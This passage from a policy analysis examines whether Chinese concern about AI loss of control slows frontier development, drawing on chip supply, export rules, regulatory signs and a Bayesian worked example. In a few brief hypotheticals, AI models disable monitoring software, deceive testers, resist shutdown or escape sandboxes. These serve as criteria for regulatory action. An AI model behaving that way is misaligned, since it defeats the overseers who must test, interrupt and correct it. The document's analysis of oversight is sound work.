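The H20 was poorly suited to this test because it has only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power and is most useful for inference. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the ban, but these had only as much arithmetic power as about 224,000 H100s. The ban therefore probably limited how many users a company could serve more than how large a model it could train. It could still have slowed training if companies moved better chips to inference to replace the H20s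 they could no longer buy.

The available estimates of training compute do not show a clear effect. Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek are 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations for the May 2025 version of R1 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for V3.2, released that December. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, from September and December, are both at 4.4 × 10²⁴. Either a fixed supply of chips or a deliberate limit on model size could explain such flat figures. But developers also release several versions built on the same large training run, which would keep the figures flat whatever the supply of chips.

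The reversal did not bring in many new chips either. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged risks that someone could track or remotely control the H20. ServerNews mentions a later Chinese ban on the chip.

### The H200 licences

The H200 should have been a much better test. It is good for training, and Chinese alternatives cannot yet match it. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes it as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales, and in January the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. But for most of the next year, very few chips reached mainland China:

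| Date in 2026 | Deliveries of H200s to China |
|---|---|
| February | None sold |
| May | About ten companies cleared to buy up to 75,000 each, but none delivered |
| July | "Very few" exports, according to a US official |
| August | First deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent |
| November | About 10,000 each for several large internet companies; about 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong |

The entries come, in order, from Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

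Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October. It has not explained why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

The Hong Kong stockpile is hard to reconcile with these sales. At about $27,000 each, the price ServerNews reported, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the 600,000 as sold, or that figure, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high.

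The deliveries inside China are too small to show much about whether developers are holding back for safety or are short of chips. For ByteDance, 10,000 chips are about 2 percent of what its planned Nvidia budget for 2026 could have bought at that price. That many could make a visible difference to a smaller laboratory. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 H200s running for three months could do about five times as much computing as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. But the known deliveries went to large companies, which have many other uses for the chips, and any model they trained on them might not come out until 2027.

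Prices suggest that computing power is still scarce in China. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that complies with US controls. Laboratories with spare training chips could sell them or rent them out at these prices, so it is unlikely that worry about losing control of AI is keeping large numbers of good chips idle.

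### The growth in Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production nearly doubles between 2025 and 2026, but this may not be the increase in supply that the test needs. Half of the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026 are the 950PR, which Huawei designed for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's question, because this stage needs less of the scarce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of the 950DT, a version with much faster memory, which Huawei was not due to ship until the last quarter of 2026.

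Most of the growth therefore resembles the last row of the table on the two laboratories. A company desperate to train a bigger model might still use its new Huawei chips mainly to serve customers. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so a laboratory could need extra months to get a large training run working. An outsider who saw new chips arrive but no bigger model could easily mistake these technical problems for caution.

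Chinese companies may also lose computing capacity overseas. The American restrictions of November 2026 on remote access to chips limit chip sales to the overseas data centres that would provide it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Remote access is the largest item in Zakaria's estimate. He thinks Chinese companies probably can't use it for large training runs because sending data over long distances takes too long. This is debatable, because the chips in a training run mainly need fast connections to each other. If a laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia postpones a model in 2027, the new restriction will be an obvious explanation.

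### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips

By 2026, Beijing was contributing to the chip shortage along with Washington. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that when Trump allowed H200 sales, Chinese officials held emergency meetings, and the NDRC and the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set proportion of domestic chips with their H200s. Geo News' *China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal* (2025) reported that buyers would also have to explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. By May 2026, companies with American approval to buy H200s had pulled back from buying them after guidance from Beijing.

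If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they have about a third as much computing power as ChinaTalk counted inside China. By choosing to keep them out, Beijing is probably making Chinese frontier development slower than it could be.

The reasons officials and industry figures give for avoiding imported chips have little to do with losing control of AI. Xi called for home-grown chips at the 2025 study session, which the newsletter Sinocism took as bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei. Officials worry that imports would slow the domestic chip industry. They also reportedly fear hidden vulnerabilities, because H200s have to reach China through the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. That fear is a matter of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, but it concerns what foreigners might do with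 the chips, not how a Chinese model might behave. In January 2026 Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association urged companies to be cautious about ordering H200s and questioned Washington's "true strategic intent".

How officials ration the chips is better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and that Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. According to CNA's account of the report, total approvals could come to fewer than 200,000 chips. A government that limited imports because it feared more powerful models would let companies buy chips for inference but make it hard to buy them for training. It would also ask applicants how their current models behave in safety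 tests, and none of the published accounts mentions officials asking this.

So these limits do not count as restraint in the sense used here. But they weaken the argument that Beijing is too afraid of falling behind to ever accept a delay, because leaders that afraid would probably have let the H200s in. China's leaders seem willing to accept slower progress now for greater independence later, which suggests that they could accept a delay for safety if they thought it equally important. However, independence in chips should eventually make Chinese AI stronger, so officials can see the current delay as an investment. A pause to fix a dangerous model might be harder to justify that way.

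### What the shortage hides

Outsiders can learn some things about restraint even while chips are scarce. High prices and large orders are good evidence that companies want more computing power than they have, and evidence against the idea that Chinese laboratories have plenty of good training chips and are choosing not to use them. A company could still have postponed one training run for a few weeks without affecting the market.

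It is much harder to know what the laboratories would do with more chips. Suppose a laboratory can use 20,000 chips for training and its managers have privately decided never to use more than 50,000 without new safety tests. Today it would behave the same as it would without that limit, so the shortage could be hiding whether laboratories have a serious commitment to safety.

It is also hard to tell whether the government wants restraint. If officials wanted slower frontier development, they could let the chip shortage slow it and avoid a difficult argument with the companies. If they did not care about slowing it, they would behave in much the same way. Their support for Huawei and their preference for using H200s in training suggest that they want larger models, but neither shows what they would do if one began to resist its operators.

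Comparing companies within China might help a little. If the firms with the most chips did not train larger models than the firms with the fewest, something other than chips would probably be limiting the firms that have the most. But ByteDance has hundreds of millions of chatbot users to serve and DeepSeek does not, so a difference in what they train could easily come from their different businesses.

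Scarcity also makes genuine restraint more convincing. At October's prices, 10,000 H200s in servers would cost about 7.5 billion yuan. A company that left them idle for two months while it investigated a model that had disabled its monitoring software would be giving up very valuable computing time. But outsiders rarely know how a particular group of chips is being used.

A clear test may well be a long way off. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Beijing could bring the test forward by allowing the chips in Hong Kong into the mainland. A laboratory limited mainly by chips should then train a noticeably larger model within several months. But a sudden increase in supply might lead Beijing to tighten its rules, as the Carnegie Endowment's model of policy swings would predict. If training runs stayed small after the chips arrived, we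 would still need to find out whether the laboratories had been cautious all along or officials had only just told them to be.

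## Signs that would show safety concern constraining frontier AI

The three readings of Beijing's concern predict different behaviour. If the concern is becoming policy (the policy reading), officials should at some point make a laboratory wait. If leaders are worried but think they can manage the danger without slowing development (the management reading), they should demand more tests and reports while letting training continue. If the concern mainly serves other aims (the rhetoric reading), officials should keep giving speeches about it but not require laboratories to pass a test for loss of control.

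The most useful signs are those that only one reading predicts. The table ranks eight signs by how well they would distinguish between the readings if outsiders could confirm them.

| Sign | Who could see it | Other likely causes | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company delays, withholds or keeps a frontier model closed, citing loss of control | The company; outsiders if it explains why | Chip shortage, poor results, politics, publicity | No public Chinese case |
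| 2. Regulators punish a company for failing a loss-of-control test | The company; the public if regulators announce it | A political dispute with the company | No known case |
| 3. A laboratory leaves good training chips idle | The laboratory and its suppliers | Lack of customers, software problems | No known case; chips still scarce |
| 4. A named body gains power to stop a training run | Anyone who reads the rule | A wish for political control | No known body |
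| 5. Developers have a binding duty to test for loss of control | Anyone who reads the rule | Ordinary product safety | None in force; agent standard in preparation |
| 6. The state limits open-weight release above a stated capability | Anyone who reads the rule | Keeping technology in China | Draft with thresholds, but easy licences |
| 7. Developers must report loss-of-control incidents | Regulators; outsiders can read the rule | Cybersecurity, diplomacy | Serious cyber incidents only |
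| 8. Safety spending grows faster than capability spending | Finance officials | Relabelled security or censorship work | No usable figures |

### What would count

A company's statement that it had delayed a model for safety reasons would not be enough evidence, because calling a model "too dangerous to release" also advertises its capability. The statement would be more convincing if the company described the behaviour that worried it, published the test and said what it would have to fix. If engineers stopped a training run on their own initiative, that would be restraint, but it would be little evidence of official concern unless a regulator had asked for the test or the delay.

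A penalty would be almost as strong a sign, because it would show that a company can fail. It would count only if regulators fined a company, suspended its service or kept its product off the market because its model had, for example, deceived testers or resisted shutdown. A fine for politically unacceptable answers would not count, even if the official notice called it a matter of *anquan*.

A power to stop training runs would be stronger evidence of constraint than a duty to test models, because the management reading also predicts testing. A binding duty to test would be strong evidence against the rhetoric reading, but it could not show whether officials would accept a delay. Required testing during training would be better evidence than required testing before release, because it would also cover models that a company uses only in-house.

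The planned agent standard is the most likely source of such a duty. The national standards authority approved the project in July 2026, according to 新华网's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). The standard covers agents offered to the public and should give regulators a legal basis for deciding which products to allow on the market, so including a pass-or-fail test of whether a person can interrupt an agent would be a real sign of constraint. But the standard does not cover a laboratory's own use of an agent to build the next model.

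Few outsiders could observe what happens inside AI laboratories. CNA notes that China relies on standards, assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed placing the independent monitors in AI companies that Anthropic has advocated.

A duty to report incidents would be more useful if it covered near misses. Paul Triolo told VOA that the planned US-China alert channel could work only if both countries required their main AI companies to report serious incidents. He suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Under Chan's higher threshold, an agent that escaped from a sandbox without doing damage would probably go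 unreported.

Spending comes last because growth from a tiny base can look more impressive than it is. If Beijing raised a safety budget from 10 million to 30 million yuan while capability spending rose from 10 billion to 15 billion, the safety budget would have grown much faster in percentage terms, but the gap would have widened by almost 5 billion yuan.

### The draft limits on exporting models

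Limits on open weights are the sign that came closest to appearing in 2026. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any of three conditions, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

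- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, number of uses or safety.

By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third is much vaguer because rankings disagree and the draft does not specify which one to use.

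The commerce ministry justified the controls partly in terms of loss of control. Its answers to reporters, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), refer to preventing technology from getting out of control (失控) and spreading improperly. But that sentence also covers biomedicine and solar power, so it does not refer specifically to AI resisting its operators. The ministry used Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" when discussing software that generates malicious code, which it feared non-state groups might obtain, so its main worry there seems to be misuse by people.

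The ministry also promised automatic licences for companies that make AI technology open-source, so they could release a model almost as soon as they filed. They would not need a licence to let foreigners use a model through an app or a paid connection to their servers. Weights already public would be exempt, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final.

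These licensing rules were still only proposals, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect on 16 October, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to a social media account run by the state broadcaster and quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), though the broadcaster had an interest in showing that the rules were harmless. *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), also from etnet, lists the main details that companies must register, which include the technology's recipient, destination, use and price but not safety test results.

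Commercial protection explains the draft better than fear of losing control does. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, describes it as a way to guard China's core assets, and ChinaTalk also sees the controls on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property. The top-ten condition supports this reading because a model could need a licence for ranking among the world's safest, and a rule meant to hold back dangerous models would be unlikely to require that.

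The final rules could still become a sign of restraint if officials denied the automatic licence to models that had evaded their operators in tests. That restraint would apply only to release.

### A worked update

One can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a sign should change someone's mind. Each reading's earlier probability is multiplied by the chance of seeing the sign if that reading were true. Dividing each of the three results by their sum gives the new probabilities.

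The figures in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives the policy reading a 20 percent probability, the management reading 50 percent and the rhetoric reading 30 percent. The middle columns show how likely each event would be over the next six months under each reading, and the last column shows the new probability of the policy reading.

| Event | If policy | If management | If rhetoric | Policy reading afterwards |
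|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another speech about human control | 95% | 90% | 85% | 21% |
| An unexplained delay to a model | 40% | 35% | 35% | 22% |
| A binding loss-of-control test | 40% | 30% | 5% | 33% |
| Regulators halt a run after a failed shutdown test | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 78% |
| No halted run | 80% | 98% | 99.5% | 17% |

For the halted run, the three products are 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01 and 0.30 × 0.005 = 0.0015. They add up to 0.0515, and 0.04 divided by 0.0515 is about 78 percent.

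A speech barely changes the estimate because Xi would probably give it under any of the readings. His request to Trump in Shenzhen to "ensure that AI remains under human control", quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), repeated what he had said in July and September. If ten such speeches were independent, they would raise the probability of the policy reading from 20 to 34 percent, but drafters copy phrases from one speech to the next, so the real effect should be much smaller.

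The binding test cuts the probability of the rhetoric reading from 30 to about 6 percent, and the other two readings split the difference about equally. The management reading rises to 61 percent, still almost twice as likely as the policy reading. Someone who saw China adopt a strict agent standard should therefore become much more confident that the concern is sincere, but only somewhat more confident that it will slow frontier development.

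In the last row, six months without a halted run lower the estimate by only 3 points, because a halt is unlikely in any half-year even under the policy reading. The absence of a halt would count for much more if Chinese models repeatedly escaped from tests and officials still stopped nothing.

### Restraint ordered in private

The Chinese government could order a laboratory to stop a training run without announcing it. Officials might not want the US government to know that a leading Chinese company had fallen behind, and the company might not want to alarm its investors. If the Chinese government wanted credit for responsible behaviour, it would have a reason to publicise the order, but it might prefer to wait until the problem was fixed.

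A private order could still leave traces:

- **Hiring.** A laboratory that had to pass new tests would need people to run them. Advertisements for specialists in deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown would be more telling than ones for "AI safety" staff. The Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so the new jobs might be in a legal or compliance department. A company could also hire these specialists because its customers wanted more reliable agents.
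- **Procurement.** State testing centres might invite bids for sealed test environments or for help in evaluating unreleased models. A private laboratory would leave fewer public records, but it might rent out chips it had reserved for training. It might do that because it was short of money, too.
- **Release dates.** One late model is weak evidence. If several laboratories with different chip supplies all postponed models at about the same time, an order would be more plausible, although a new export rule could have the same effect. The date of a model's most recent training data also helps. If the data stopped in January and the model came out in November, the company may have held back a finished model, but it may also have spent those months improving it.
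- **Papers.** Researchers might publish tests of an unnamed model, or write with staff from a state testing centre for the first time. A sudden fall in papers about training methods could point to a pause, but companies also stop publishing to protect trade secrets.

Any one of these signs would be weak evidence, but several together could be strong evidence, particularly if they began soon after a serious incident. For example, job advertisements for shutdown testing in March, a state tender in April and three delayed model releases in the summer would be hard to explain by a chip shortage alone.

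The export rules show how policy discussed in private can become public. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been holding closed-door talks with companies since June 2026 about limiting foreign access to advanced models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The press reported the talks in July, about three months before the draft rules appeared. But the talks involved at least two government bodies and several companies, so they were more likely to leak than an order to one laboratory.

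Observers could easily miss a two-week pause at a single company. A year-long limit on every leading laboratory would be much harder to hide, because it would affect chip purchases, hiring and the release of many models. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence against brief, private restraint and fairly good evidence against a broad slowdown.

### Earlier lists of what to watch

Analysts have published their own lists, though most are lists of questions rather than forecasts with probabilities. In early 2025 Concordia AI asked how the government would carry out the Third Plenum's promise of AI safety oversight, especially whether it would produce a national AI law or new institutions. It also asked how companies would implement their safety commitments. By late 2026 the clearest progress was in standards, and neither the law nor the new institutions had appeared.

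These are good questions, but a new law or agency could satisfy them without constraining a frontier laboratory. Sheehan's 2024 list is better because it includes a requirement to run frontier safety tests, which had not appeared either.

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed a simpler test for the following month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The test was how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Xi's speech at the 2026 conference clearly meets the first criterion. The approval of the agent standard, reported 11 days later, partly meets the second, although officials must have started preparing it before he spoke.

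MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, accepts much weaker evidence in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The paper collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. These statements are reasonable grounds for starting negotiations, but as evidence of restraint they belong with the speeches in the worked example, because an official can make such a statement without delaying anything.

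Compliance Week, a trade publication, expects Beijing to extend its existing filing system when a Chinese model becomes as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos. That forecast is untested but plausible, since regulators already get access to public chatbots before launch and had registered 302 generative AI systems by the end of 2024. The Asia Society was more doubtful. After the Shanghai conference in July 2026, it judged that proposals framed around loss of control were unlikely to win support from Chinese officials, who were still focused on content and information security. The September framework's long passages on agents that evade control are some evidence against that judgement.

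### Dates ahead

Several events in the next year should provide better evidence, although the most important ones have no fixed date.

| When | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Expected Trump-Xi meeting at the G20 summit in Miami | A written agreement on testing, or a promise to make companies report incidents |
| 10 January 2027 | Trade truce due to expire | Whether work on AI safety continues if trade relations worsen |
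| March 2027 | Usual time for the annual session of China's legislature | A draft AI law, or powers over training as well as public services |
| July 2027 | Usual time for the World AI Conference | Dates, budgets or named agencies, rather than another warning |
| September 2027 | Month in which TC260 has released each framework so far | A test result or risk grade that means a developer must stop |
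| No date set | Final export-control list | Whether open release still gets an automatic licence |
| No date set | Agent safety standard | A hard test of human control, and whether regulators punish failure |

Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) lists the Miami meeting, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives the truce date. Neither event will directly show what happens in a laboratory. But if the truce lapsed and Beijing kept tightening its domestic rules on loss of control, it would be harder to argue that the rules exist to win concessions from Washington. If Beijing stopped work on the rules when the truce lapsed, that would support the view that its concern is rhetoric.

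The public comment period for the export rules ended on 15 November, so the final text could come at any time. The agent standard may take longer, and its first year in force will be more informative than its publication. If regulators keep a popular agent off the market because people cannot reliably interrupt it, that would show that a Chinese company can fail a test of human control. Their decision about what the company may do with its next training run would then be a harder test of the management reading.
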